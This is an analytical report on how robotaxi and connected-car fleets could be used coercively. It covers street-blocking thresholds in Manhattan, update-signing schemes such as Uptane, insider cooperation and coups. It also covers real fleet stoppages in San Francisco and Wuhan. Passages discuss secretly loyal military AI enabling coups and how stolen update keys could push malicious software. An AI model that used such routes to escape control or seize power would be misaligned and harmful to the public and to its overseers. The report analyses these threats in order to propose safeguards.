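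The model leaves out panic, traffic that spills from a blocked street into the next one, and people who get out and walk in the road. Peter Yunker, who helped lead the study, said that including such effects would probably lower the number of cars needed, and that cities without a regular grid, such as Boston and Los Angeles, could do worse than Manhattan. But the model makes the city look more fragile by assuming that nobody tows or pushes a stopped car or uses the pavement to drive round it, and by treating every single-lane street as blocked as soon as any car in the city has stopped.

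Vivek and colleagues found that more than 95 per cent of Manhattan's street network stayed connected with fewer than about 2,500 stopped cars, or about 42 per square kilometre. Present robotaxi fleets are far less dense than this. Waymo's density is one-thirtieth of that figure in the Bay Area and slightly more than one-fifteenth in Los Angeles. At its Bay Area density, Waymo would have about 80 cars in Manhattan.

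Measuring by share of traffic gives a similar result. At the national rate of car ownership, the three Bay Area counties would have about 3 million vehicles, with an average of roughly 150,000 moving at any time. Waymo's 720 cars on the road would be about 0.5 per cent of those moving vehicles, one twentieth of the share that would hold up emergency vehicles in Manhattan at rush hour. Actual stoppages of robotaxi fleets so far have also involved a tiny part of a city's traffic.

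A small number of machines can still do local damage. In one of the simulations, 2,500 stopped cars scattered across Manhattan happened by chance to block more than 70 per cent of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park. One part of a city can therefore be seriously obstructed without the citywide average showing it, so density alone is a poor guide to whether machines are near places that matter.

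Large carmakers come much closer to the thresholds. Honda, Toyota, Ford and General Motors each accounted for about 10 per cent of the vehicles registered in New York State. Vivek and colleagues estimated that stopping all of one maker's cars at rush hour would have a more than 40 per cent chance of breaking up Manhattan's street network, rising to more than 95 per cent with two makers' cars. But many of those cars were too old to receive remote commands. The Teslas in the American recall are about 0.7 per cent of the country's vehicles, and Tesla would need about 14 times as many to reach 10 per cent.

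Vivek and colleagues recommend dividing the cars among separate communication networks. If each of 20 networks served 5 per cent of connected vehicles, hacking one would have a less than 10 per cent chance of splitting the city. The danger depends on the largest share of traffic that a single party can stop, so a city whose connected cars come from many unrelated makers is safer than one would expect from their total number.

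### Why states concentrate their forces

A wide spread can also be a weakness. A commander who scatters troops across a country risks being outnumbered everywhere, while an opponent who gathers their forces can win in one place and then move to the next.

Lanchester's square law can be used to estimate how much dispersal weakens a force. A force that has to fight in two separate halves, one after the other, is only as strong as a united force 71 per cent of its size, because the squares of the two halves add up to half the square of the whole. By the same calculation, Waymo's September fleet of about 3,800 cars in 14 regions would be only as strong as about 1,640 cars in one place. The square law is a poor model of obstruction, but in any contest where the cars had to hold their ground together against people trying to remove them, the fleet would lose more than half its strength through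 dispersal.

The American government concentrated thousands of immigration agents in and around Minneapolis in the winter of 2025–26. Operation Metro Surge began on 1 December and lasted about 10 weeks, according to FOX 9's *Operation Metro Surge*. By early January the government said it had sent 2,000 agents, about 9 per cent of the staff of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), to a state with less than 2 per cent of the country's population. The 3,000 agents then expected would be five times the size of the Minneapolis police and close to the size of the ten largest local forces combined, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Homeland Security presence in Minnesota dwarfs Twin Cities’ largest police forces* (2026).

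The totals vary depending on what is counted. A government lawyer told a federal judge that more than 3,000 officers were in Minnesota, at least 2,000 of them from ICE and 1,000 from the border agencies (FOX 9's *ICE in MN*). The City of Minneapolis' *Community impacts from Operation Metro Surge* puts the number brought in at more than 4,000. Agents came at different times and stayed for different periods, as the local news site Sahan Journal reported, so more took part than were present on any one day.

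Three thousand agents amounted to nearly one for every 1,000 people in the metropolitan area, about a twentieth of the ratio that Quinlivan associated with controlling a population. The operation still affected many people who were not arrested. The city estimates that about 29 per cent of residents missed medical appointments, businesses lost $445 million in revenue and workers lost $153 million in wages. The city had sued to stop the operation, so these figures come from one side of a dispute. They are still evidence that a concentrated force can change people's behaviour with far fewer members than it would need to control them, provided that people fear what each member can do. Robotaxis cannot arrest anyone, so an equal density of cars would not have the same effect.

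A fleet operator would also find it much harder to concentrate its cars in one city. Three thousand cars would be two thirds of Waymo's national fleet. The cars could gather quickly within one service area, but they could not drive themselves from Phoenix to Minneapolis. The company would have to load them onto trucks, whereas federal agents can fly.

States also face limits when they concentrate their forces. Putting 3,000 agents in each of Waymo's 14 regions at once would have required 42,000, nearly twice ICE's total staff of 22,000. If a fleet caused trouble in many cities at once, the government would have to rely on local police in most of them. Courts can also restrict deployments. The government sent more than 4,000 National Guard troops and 700 Marines to Los Angeles to deal with protests in 2025, but President Trump withdrew the Guard at the end of the year after legal setbacks.

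A fleet's advantage in the first hours would shrink as outside forces arrived. The government took about five weeks to build up its first 2,000 agents in Minnesota, though it could presumably have moved faster in an emergency. Covering many cities would help an operator cause brief disruption but would hardly help it keep control of any one place.

### Cars near military bases

Several governments already treat the location of ordinary cars as a danger, whatever the size of the fleet. In August 2025 the Israeli military banned Chinese-made vehicles from its bases and told people to park them outside or well away from the perimeter, according to The JC, a British Jewish newspaper. It later began taking back about 600 Chinese-made Chery cars it had issued to its officers, because earlier measures to secure them had not been sufficient (CTech's *IDF to remove hundreds of Chinese-made vehicles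 over espionage fears*). Officers drove these cars into military bases every day, though they were a trivial share of Israel's traffic.

Poland banned Chinese-made vehicles from all secure military sites in February 2026 (Notes from Poland, 2026). Other private cars may enter only if their owners switch off any equipment that records position, images or sound. Germany restricts some connected cars at sensitive sites, and soldiers who drive one must park outside and walk in (Potter, *Germany Restricts BYD, Nio And Geely Cars At Military Sites*). In October the American military announced a ban on cars from the Chinese maker BYD at Kadena Air Base in Japan (AsiaOne, *US military bans BYD vehicles from strategic air base in Japan*, 2026).

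The practice is neither universal nor aimed only at China. Australia had taken no such step by late October (CNA's *Australia has not taken steps to ban Chinese EVs at bases* (2026)). Austria has barred Teslas as well as Chinese cars, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Austria bans all Chinese cars, Teslas from entering military bases*. Groothuis and Nagtegaal (2023), two members of the European Parliament, pointed out in *Security concerns around Chinese electric vehicles* that China had already kept Teslas away from military bases and some political events.

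British policy on Chinese-made vehicles varies between military sites. In *China* (Coaker, 2025), a written answer to Parliament, a defence minister said that no central policy restricted the vehicles' movement but that individual sites might have stricter rules. Staff at RAF Wyton, an air force base in eastern England, had to park electric cars with Chinese technology at least two miles from key buildings, according to GB News' *Electric cars with 'Chinese components blocked from military sites across UK'*, which cites The i Paper.

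Espionage is the main concern in nearly all these cases. Officials worry that cameras, microphones and location data could reveal what happens on a base. An Austrian military spokesman said that Chinese cars were sending camera data to Chinese intelligence, but the Free Press Journal's *Chinese Electric Vehicles Pose Growing Espionage Threat To US Military Bases Overseas* (2026) reports that nobody has proved that sensitive information was sent to Beijing. Britain is a partial exception. The UK Defence Journal reported that in April 2026 another defence minister confirmed the government was also examining whether someone could disable Chinese-made cars remotely. Disabling cars would be a form of obstruction, and therefore a form of coercive potential.

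Rules written to prevent spying only partly prevent obstruction. A ban on entering a base keeps cameras away from the runway, but a row of cars can still be parked just outside the gate, where they would be most in the way if they stopped working or moved without their owners. A minimum distance, like the two miles at RAF Wyton, deals with both problems.

Regulators could apply a minimum distance to robotaxis more easily than to private cars, because a robotaxi already keeps to its service area. They could require operators to exclude the streets around a power station or an army barracks, and few passengers would notice. Hospitals, railway stations and airports are harder to exclude, because they are among the places where people most need a taxi.

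## Central software control as the measure

An exclusion zone around a barracks or a power station is marked on a digital map, and the operator that sets it can also remove it. Software also controls how a robotaxi responds to a pedestrian and when it pulls over. What an operator could make its fleet do therefore depends on how much control it has over that software and how many people have to go along with an order.

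### A scale of control

A company may be able to observe its machines, stop them, change their software, or direct them in real time, which means telling many of them at once where to go. Each of these usually gives it more power than the one before, but a company can have one kind of control without the others. For example, American car lenders have fitted borrowers' cars with devices that can keep the engine from starting. The New York Times reported that about two million cars had one by 2014. The lenders could not rewrite the cars' software or drive them anywhere, but they could coerce people who fell behind on their payments by stranding them, and much of this was legal.

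A company needs observation to use the other kinds of control well, even though observation itself is not coercion. For example, it cannot send cars to block a street without knowing which ones are nearby.

| Fleet | Observe | Stop | Change software | Direct in real time | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, mostly by setting destinations | The car's own driving system can reject advice |
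| Delivery drones | Yes | Yes, by recalling or landing them | Yes | Yes | Battery, range and payload |
| Delivery robots | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low speed and weight |
| Warehouse robots | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | They cannot leave the building |
| Remotely updatable cars | Yes | Some models | Yes, usually once the owner accepts | Not in normal use | Owner and driver |
| Other connected cars | Often | Some models | Often only maps and entertainment | No | Owner, driver and older electronics |

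Warehouse robots are the most tightly controlled, since the building's software assigns almost every movement. A robotaxi company can change how its whole fleet behaves with one software update. A police chief can track officers and direct them by radio, but changing how the whole force behaves takes months of retraining.

The owner of a private car usually has to accept software updates and can postpone them for weeks. An alert driver can also often overrule bad software, because in most cars the steering wheel and brake pedal still have a physical link to the wheels and brakes. However, the request for the owner's consent is part of the carmaker's own software, so a future update could remove it. There is also no driver to intervene in a parked car or in a Cybercab, which has no steering wheel.

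Some private cars could already move up the scale of central software control. In June 2025, Tesla had a new Model Y drive itself from the factory in Austin to the buyer's home with nobody inside. Tesla had to choose the route and prepare the trip, so the delivery is weak evidence that it could send out thousands of customers' cars. But it does show that an updatable car and a robotaxi can have the same hardware and differ in their software and permits.

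### How an over-the-air update reaches a car

Carmakers rarely publish the details of their update systems. Uptane, an open standard for securing vehicle updates, comes with detailed guidance on how to run an update system, but a given company may do things differently.

An update begins when engineers write software for one or more of a car's dozens of small computers, known as electronic control units. They test it in simulation and on test vehicles, then package it as a file called an image. Suppliers that make the brakes or steering often write the software for those parts.

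Next, someone signs the software image by using a secret key to compute a number from the file, called a digital signature. The car checks the signature with a matching public key and rejects any file that fails. Whoever holds the secret keys therefore decides what software the cars will accept.

Uptane divides this power between two servers. The image repository stores the software, and human administrators sign its contents with keys they keep offline, for example on a USB stick in a safe deposit box. The director repository chooses which image each car gets. It has to respond to requests from cars at any hour, so it runs automatically and keeps most of its keys online.

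When a car contacts the director, it sends a signed list of the software it is running. The director checks the signature, works out which new images are compatible and signs a set of instructions for that car. The car's main computer then checks the signatures from both servers before installing anything. Some small control units are too slow for this and check only the director's signature, so an attacker with the director's key and access to the car's internal network could make them run malicious software.

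Companies usually release an update in stages, perhaps first to employees' cars, then to 1 per cent of customers, and to everyone only if no problems appear. This protects against mistakes but does little to prevent deliberate misuse by the company, which sets the stages and can skip them.

The car must also be in a fit state to install the update. One requirement is enough battery power to finish the installation, according to slides from the carmaker Stellantis on the United Nations rules for vehicle software (Zastrow, 2021). The vehicle must be in a safe state throughout, which in practice often means parked, according to the software company itemis. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires that the user be told beforehand what the update is for, what it will change and how long it will take, but this notice does not give the user the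 power to refuse the update.

If an update fails to install, the car restores the earlier version. This protects against a corrupted file or a flat battery. It would not undo a harmful update that installed correctly, because the car can check whether the software is genuine and complete but not what the company intends to do with it. The company would have to send another update to reverse the change.

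A robotaxi operator could block a street without updating its cars' software. It already sends each car a destination many times a day, and the car's existing software acts on the instruction within seconds. Sending 500 cars to the same bridge would take 500 ordinary instructions. The operator would need an update only to make the cars do something their current software forbids, such as refusing to move for a police officer or pushing through a crowd. Safeguards on updates therefore protect much better against the worst uses of a fleet than against simple obstruction.

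### How many people have to cooperate

No large carmaker or robotaxi company appears to have published how many employees must approve an update or a fleet-wide instruction. Uptane's recommendations give some idea of what a careful company might do.

Root keys, the most powerful, determine whose other signatures count. Uptane recommends that if there are eight administrators, at least five sign any root-level change. Its example for the main keys that approve software images requires three signatures out of four. A supplier that signs software for its own parts might need only one out of two, so that it can keep signing if it loses a key. More signatures are advisable where a stolen key would put more control units at risk.

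These thresholds make a large difference if keyholders judge an order to be unlawful. Suppose each keyholder independently has a one-in-five chance of complying. The company would find enough willing signers 36 per cent of the time under a one-of-two rule, 3 per cent under three-of-four, and 1 per cent under five-of-eight. If each had an even chance of complying, the figures would be 75, 31 and 36 per cent. Five-of-eight is then slightly easier to satisfy than three-of-four, because three people can refuse instead of one.

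Real keyholders would not decide independently. A chief executive could choose them for their loyalty or replace those who objected. They might also sign an update without knowing what was in it, since a routine update to a driving system can contain thousands of changes and few people read them all. A handful of engineers could hide a harmful function in an update that everyone else thought was ordinary.

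A harmful update might need the knowing help of three to twenty people, counting the engineers who write the code, the testers, the keyholders and whoever starts the release. A bulk instruction to robotaxis might need one or two, if the operator lets senior dispatchers send such orders alone. These are rough guesses, but even the highest is far below the 3,000 federal agents in Minnesota, each of whom had to take part in person.

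### Obedience and coups

Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and their refusal sometimes brings down a government. In October 2000, most of the Serbian police declined to use force against crowds storming the parliament in Belgrade, and President Slobodan Milošević gave up power the next day. A machine would have carried out any order that its software allowed. A fleet could therefore have high cohesion, in the sense used earlier for states, without any of the bonds that hold an army together.

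Davidson and colleagues argue that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that this dependence spreads power through society. If AI systems that obeyed a single leader replaced those people, the leader would no longer need to win anyone over.

Legislators and the public would probably push for military machines that follow the law, but a leader might still get machines loyal to them for several reasons. A head of state already has formal authority over the armed forces and could use it to demand obedience. Rules for when a machine should disobey are hard to write, particularly for a constitutional crisis in which courts and ministers disagree about what is legal. A war or the threat of one could also lead a government to deploy the machines before anyone had settled the question.

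A coup also requires much less obedience than one might think. *Seizing Power* (2014), by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, treats military coups more as contests of coordination than as battles, an argument Davidson explained to the podcast host Daniel Filan in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Hardly any officers want to fight fellow soldiers, so each tries to join the winning side, based on what the others seem likely to do. Plotters therefore try to make it look as if they have already succeeded. They seize a radio station and announce, without exaggerating too much, that the senior generals support them. Sometimes they gather the top commanders, declare that everyone present has agreed, and wait for objections.

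A simple model shows why this can work. Let *p* be the chance, in an officer's mind, that the coup will succeed. Let *F* be the cost of having joined a coup that fails, and *S* the cost of having opposed one that succeeds. Joining has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F* and opposing has an expected cost of *pS*, so the officer does better to join when

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *S*)

If the penalty for joining a failed coup is three times as bad as the penalty for backing the losing government, an officer joins once *p*, their estimate of the probability that the coup succeeds, passes 75 per cent. The officer's opinion of the government does not enter the calculation. A believable broadcast can raise *p* for everyone at once, so a minority can win even when most soldiers prefer the old government.

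Many officers do nothing during a coup, which also helps the plotters. Davidson told Filan that a coup could succeed if 10 per cent of a country's military AI systems were secretly loyal to one person and the rest did not intervene.

Unlike the officers in this contest, cars have no expectations that a broadcast could change, and an operator does not have to persuade each car that the others will join. A fleet could still influence the officers by blocking the roads to a barracks, which might delay loyal troops and make the government look helpless. But officers would need a new government to rally to, and a taxi company could not offer one unless it was working with politicians or generals. On Singh's account, a fleet would be more useful in support of someone else's coup than as the main force in a coup by its operator.

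Davidson and colleagues' argument also applies only partly to today's fleets. It concerns AI far more capable than any they knew of in April 2025, and the part about loyalty depends on governments putting such systems into their armies. They thought it would be riskier and less plausible for a chief executive to secretly build a military force from scratch than to gain industrial dominance first and then convert factories and robots to military use. A company with a few thousand taxis is far from industrial dominance.

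A robotaxi operator has one advantage over an AI company trying to control an army through its software, because everyone knows that the cars take the operator's orders and it has no secret loyalty to hide. The AI company would have to hide a secret loyalty inside systems it had sold to the army, which Davidson told Filan could be technically very hard. Somebody might find the evidence years later with a better test. An army's equipment would also run on hundreds of different AI systems, so controlling one model might not be enough.

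Filan asked why arms manufacturers had never used their own fighter planes to seize power. Davidson answered that they need soldiers to operate the weapons and that several rival suppliers would have to collude. A robotaxi company does not need drivers, so the only remaining obstacle is the need for rivals to collude, and that depends on how the market develops.

### Ownership, office and technical command

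In October 2025 Elon Musk told investors that he was uncomfortable "building a robot army here and then being ousted". He was discussing Tesla's planned workforce of humanoid robots and a pay plan that could raise his stake in the company from 13 per cent to nearly 29 per cent. According to *Elon Musk defends $1 trillion pay package* (Fore, 2025), Musk wanted "a strong influence" over the robots but not control. He said a voting share in the mid-20s would be enough, and would still let the other shareholders fire him if he went "insane".

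These remarks treat influence over robots as a question of share ownership. Shareholders elect the board, which appoints the chief executive, who can give employees orders. Neither owning shares nor being chief executive provides the practical ability to make the machines act, which might be called technical command. That belongs to whoever has the signing keys and the dispatch system's passwords. An engineer with no shares and a modest title may have more technical command than the largest shareholder.

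Engineers normally obey the chief executive, who answers to the board, but this chain of command can fail in a crisis. If a board dismissed a chief executive who was misusing a fleet, that person would keep control of it until somebody revoked their access and the engineers stopped taking their orders. Staff do not always side with the board. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. That dispute involved no coercion, but it shows that a board may have to reverse a dismissal if staff oppose it.

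An owner's order can also have large physical effects before any board meets. Reuters reported in July 2025 that in September 2022, during a Ukrainian offensive, Musk had told a SpaceX engineer to cut the company's Starlink satellite internet service in parts of Ukraine. Staff complied and at least 100 terminals lost their connection, according to the report, which SpaceX called inaccurate. Musk had much firmer control of SpaceX, then a private company, than of Tesla. If the report is right, though, the order's immediate effect depended on the engineers obeying it.

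To judge who could use a fleet, it would help to know how many people can send a bulk command, who can override them, and how quickly the company can lock out a dismissed executive. A register of shareholders is a poor guide to who could use the fleet.

### The largest fleet under one command

A national count of robotaxis combines fleets controlled by different companies. In the United States, Waymo controls 72 per cent of the total and Tesla about 21 per cent, so Waymo's fleet is the largest force that one operator could deploy there. Control is more evenly divided in China, where Pony.ai has less than half of the combined fleet of the three large companies, even counting all its cars abroad.

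No one could use the whole national fleet unless rival companies agreed, and they would be hard to persuade to join an unlawful plan. If each of the five American operators independently had a one-in-ten chance of joining, the chance that all five would join would be one in 100,000. Each additional company also brings in more people who might call the police. Engineers at a company that refused would understand the technology and could advise the authorities on how to stop it.

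This reasoning fails when the companies share a supplier. Several may use the same driving software, and its supplier might then be able to command all of their cars. They may also depend on the same cloud computing provider or mobile network, which could stop the cars but probably not direct them.

A government can connect separate fleets by law. Under a California law that took effect in July 2026, emergency officials can keep robotaxis away from fires and crime scenes by sending the companies an electronic message that marks out an area. The companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave or avoid it. This gives public officials some real-time control over every fleet in the state, and they could also use it to clear robotaxis from an ambulance's path or from the streets around a protest. The companies' staff still carry out the order, so they could refuse one that was plainly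 unlawful.

The relevant fleet size thus depends on who is giving the orders. It is a company's own fleet if the company acts alone, but it may be the national total if a government has emergency powers. Tesla alone has two fleet sizes, one for the robotaxis it can direct and a far larger one for the customers' cars it can update.

### Refusal, arrest and a broken connection

The most natural objection is that employees would refuse. Software engineers are well paid, can easily find other jobs and are not used to obeying orders as soldiers are. Many would balk at trapping people or blocking a hospital, and any one of them could warn the police.

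In past cases, software that deceived officials stayed secret for years even though employees knew about it. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The company put it into about 11 million diesel cars and kept it secret for nearly a decade. In its 2017 guilty plea in the United States, Volkswagen admitted that some engineers had objected early on but managers went ahead. The New York Times reported in 2017 that at least 50 people at the ride-hailing company Uber knew about Greyball, a program that showed officials a fake version of the app so that they could not catch Uber's drivers. The company had used it for about three years before anyone told the press.

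Those employees took part in deception whose victims they never saw. Blocking ambulances would be harder to excuse and would be public within minutes. The cases show that software staff may go along with illegal orders when the harm is distant or easy to rationalise. An operator would be most likely to get their help by describing a blockade as a safety test or an emergency response.

Refusing an order may also only change who carries it out. Davidson and colleagues cite the Saturday Night Massacre of October 1973, when President Richard Nixon ordered the attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line carried out the dismissal. The refusals still hurt Nixon, because the public outcry led Congress to begin impeachment proceedings. In a fleet crisis, refusals might delay the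 order by a few hours and alert the authorities.

A state facing a company's fleet of thousands of cars can arrest a few executives, freeze the company's bank accounts and send officers to the control room instead of defeating each car. This is a serious weakness for any company whose staff and servers are within the state's territory. Unlike an army, a taxi company has no commanders and barracks that can hold out against arrest.

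Police who seize a fleet operator's offices may still not control the fleet. During raids in countries including France, India and Hungary, Uber used what its staff called a "kill switch" to cut office computers off from its data. It did so at least 12 times, according to files that the Guardian and its partners published in 2022. A fleet operator could do something similar and send the cars orders from abroad. The police would also need somebody to send the cars home, and if they arrested everyone who knew how, the streets would stay blocked.

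Another response is to ask the few telephone companies whose mobile networks most robotaxis rely on to disconnect them. This works best before the cars have received their instructions. Afterwards, it could leave them stuck where they are, since many robotaxis pull over when they cannot reach remote staff. It would also fail if the company had installed an update days earlier that set the cars to act at a particular time.

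A single update channel is also a target for hijackers, and several real attacks and failures have shown how much can depend on one. Under Uptane's design, someone who stole the director's online keys could choose harmful combinations of genuine software but could not make the better-protected control units accept anything new. Someone who also stole the keys to the image repository could install almost anything. Uptane recommends that the carmaker then restore its servers from an offline backup and update every vehicle by hand, perhaps at a dealership. If Tesla's American service centres could inspect 20,000 cars a day, inspecting the two million in the recall would take more than three months.

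Vermeer and colleagues suggest reducing the danger of hijacking by measures such as blocking wireless signals from unauthorised sources. They also suggest receivers that respond to a safe-shutdown signal, and an encrypted link through which an authorised person could steer a malfunctioning robot away from danger. These would help the police clear a blockade without the company's cooperation. But a shutdown signal that works on every car lets whoever holds it stop them all, so it moves central control to another party and gives hijackers another target.

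The proposal to allow software updates only through a cable would protect private cars more than robotaxis. Private owners would have to take their cars to an authorised station, so both bad updates and repairs would spread slowly. Robotaxis return to their depots to charge, often every day, so their operator could still update most of the fleet within a day or two.

### Rules on vehicle software

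Governments have begun to regulate who controls the software in cars, though coercion by a domestic company has not been their main concern. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on connected vehicles that targets foreign control. From model year 2027, it bans the import and sale of passenger cars whose connection or automated-driving software comes from companies with certain ties to China or Russia. A similar ban on connection hardware begins with model year 2030. Companies under Chinese or Russian control may not sell new connected cars in the United States even if they build them there. The department's reasons included spying and remote manipulation of cars. The rule does not limit what an American company may do with its own fleet.

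Since 2021, carmakers in China have needed approval before adding or changing automated-driving functions through an over-the-air update. Two government agencies tightened the rules in February 2025. Carmakers must file each update with the authorities before releasing it, and must get approval again if it changes technical features that the government has approved. They may not use an update to conceal a defect that calls for a recall. These rules make it harder for a carmaker to alter millions of cars without anyone outside the company knowing. They also give the state a form of central control, because it can veto any carmaker's updates.

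The United Nations rules deal mainly with procedure. Governments adopted Regulations 155 and 156 in June 2020, and an announcement carried by Newsfile at the time called them the first binding international standards in this field. They became mandatory for new vehicle types in July 2022 and for all new vehicles in July 2024, itemis reports, with the European Union as the largest market to apply them. The United States and China do not belong to the agreement behind them, though China has since written a similar national standard for updates.

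Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, requires a carmaker to manage the risk of attack along its supply chain, and to detect and respond to attacks across its fleet. The current text is UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025). According to the British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the regulation applies to cars and goods vehicles, trailers with at least one electronic control unit, and small four-wheeled vehicles with advanced automation.

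Regulation 156 covers software updates, whether sent wirelessly or installed by cable in a workshop. Software that affects a car's legal approval carries an identification number. The carmaker must know which versions each number covers and must assess whether an update requires a new approval. An authority can therefore find out what software a car should be running and who changed it. Governments are still revising the regulation. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) would adjust the certificates for a new series of amendments, because carmakers may have to change how they manage updates.

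These rules would make it riskier for a company to attempt a secret, harmful update. They barely apply to a robotaxi operator that sends its cars to a bridge with ordinary instructions, because the software does not change and there is nothing to file or approve. They also do not limit how many cars one company, or one person within it, may command.

Davidson and colleagues propose that no single person should be able to direct enough military machines to stage a coup. One way to prevent this is to give small groups of machines to different junior officers, so that a general can command them all only through human subordinates. Another is to let a large group act together only after several people have approved the order, perhaps with a court able to veto it. They also suggest buying the machines from several suppliers and fitting an off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement.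 They add that a machine's capabilities matter more than its intended purpose, so general-purpose robots that could quickly be converted to military use should have similar safeguards.

Present robotaxis fall well short of that standard, but a city could easily adopt the idea by requiring two people to approve any instruction that sends more than, say, 50 empty cars to the same neighbourhood within an hour. Counting over an hour would stop a dispatcher from avoiding the rule by splitting one large order into many small ones. Ordinary trips would not be delayed. The rule would sometimes slow a useful response, such as sending cars to evacuate people from a wildfire, and an operator might need approval every week to send cars to pick people up after a football match.

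An operator could also remove the check, because the operator runs the software that enforces it. An outside body could prevent this by holding one of the keys that the cars require before they accept a bulk instruction or a change to the approval rule. The body could block such an order but could not send one itself. However, a company with an urgent safety repair might have to wait for the body's approval.

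## What fleet-wide stoppages and remote takeovers have shown

No fleet operator appears to have used its machines to coerce a government, so evidence about how such an attempt would go has to come from accidents, safety pauses, thefts and hacks that have stopped, moved or altered many machines at once. These events are fairly good evidence of how much trouble a given number of machines can cause and how long it lasts, but much weaker evidence of whether anyone would give in to a demand.

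### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that the car can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. By early evening, requests were arriving faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited at junctions.

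Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. That was most of the roughly 1,000 cars it had in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of needing outside help. The car eventually drove on by itself after over 96 per cent of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the others. Waymo says ordinary traffic caused some of the stops.

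*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's account of a city hearing in March 2026, says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. But that figure is the number of stops, and each car stopped about twice on average.

The number of cars stopped at once would better indicate what a blockade might do. Waymo declined to tell the city how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, so only a rough estimate is possible. If the average stop lasted 10 minutes and all of them fell within three hours, about 90 cars were stopped at any one time. Spread across a third of the city's area, that is about two per square kilometre, or one twentieth of the density at which serious disruption to the street network began in the Manhattan simulations.

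According to SFCTA, at least three of the stopped cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. The dark traffic signals would have jammed many streets even without robotaxis, so nobody can say how much of the wider gridlock Waymo caused.

The city also struggled to reach the company. Its emergency management department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site. eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie then called Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the road immediately. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m., told the cars to pull over and park,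 and returned them to its depots in waves. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still off.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars, Newsday reported. Waymo did not have the capacity to help so many cars at once. A company may therefore be less able to direct a whole fleet in practice than in theory, if the cars need individual help from a few dozen people. An operator that wanted only to stop its cars would not have this problem.

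Waymo has since reduced its dependence on those people. According to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026), it can now mark an area as blacked out and tell every car there how to treat the signals, so the cars no longer need to send a request. This makes a repeat of the accident less likely, but it also increases central software control, because one message can now change how hundreds of cars behave at junctions.

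### Wuhan, March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, a city in central China. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). A later Chinese account puts the number at 80 to 100. Perhaps a tenth of the local fleet stopped, since it had more than 1,000 cars in late 2024, according to a machine-generated summary from Caixin Global.

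Many of the 100 cars stopped on Wuhan's second and third ring roads, where they caused serious congestion and several rear-end collisions, according to *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (数智研究社, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng. The police said that nobody was hurt. The company's service area in the city covers about 3,000 square kilometres, so if the cars had been spread evenly, there would have been one for every 30 square kilometres, far too few to jam a city.

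Some passengers were stuck for up to two hours on overpasses and elevated roads (Gioino 2026, Fortune). They could open the doors, but some hesitated to get out into heavy traffic, according to GDN Online. This came close to confinement, although no one intended to confine them. A passenger on a quiet street could have walked away, so the effect of each stopped car depended heavily on the road where it stopped.

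The cars most likely lost contact with the company's servers and followed a safety rule that makes them stop where they are. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a communication breakdown more likely, according to Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. Baidu had still not published the cause five months later, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). A similar but smaller failure had already happened in San Francisco in June 2022, when nearly 60 of Cruise's cars lost contact with a company server and stopped over a 90-minute period, according to WIRED.

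These failures show why disconnecting a hostile operator's fleet could backfire. China has drafted a compulsory national standard that would require cars to handle a lost connection safely on their own. If cars could reach the kerb or a car park without outside help, the authorities could cut an operator off with much less risk to traffic.

Clearing the roads took hours, but Baidu's service took months to recover. The company suspended rides throughout Wuhan on 1 April and resumed them in early August in three outer districts, according to ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). The failure also affected other companies, because the national authorities stopped issuing new robotaxi licences and prevented firms from adding cars to their fleets, Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reported. The authorities had begun granting permission again by late July, according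 to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026). Since the government reacted this way to an accident, an operator that blocked roads on purpose could expect to lose its business.

### Waymo's pauses in 2026

Waymo has also stopped parts of its fleet deliberately. In May 2026 it suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and problems with flooded roads. A day later it took its cars off freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami because the cars handled construction zones badly, according to SFist (2026). Freeway rides returned gradually from late July.

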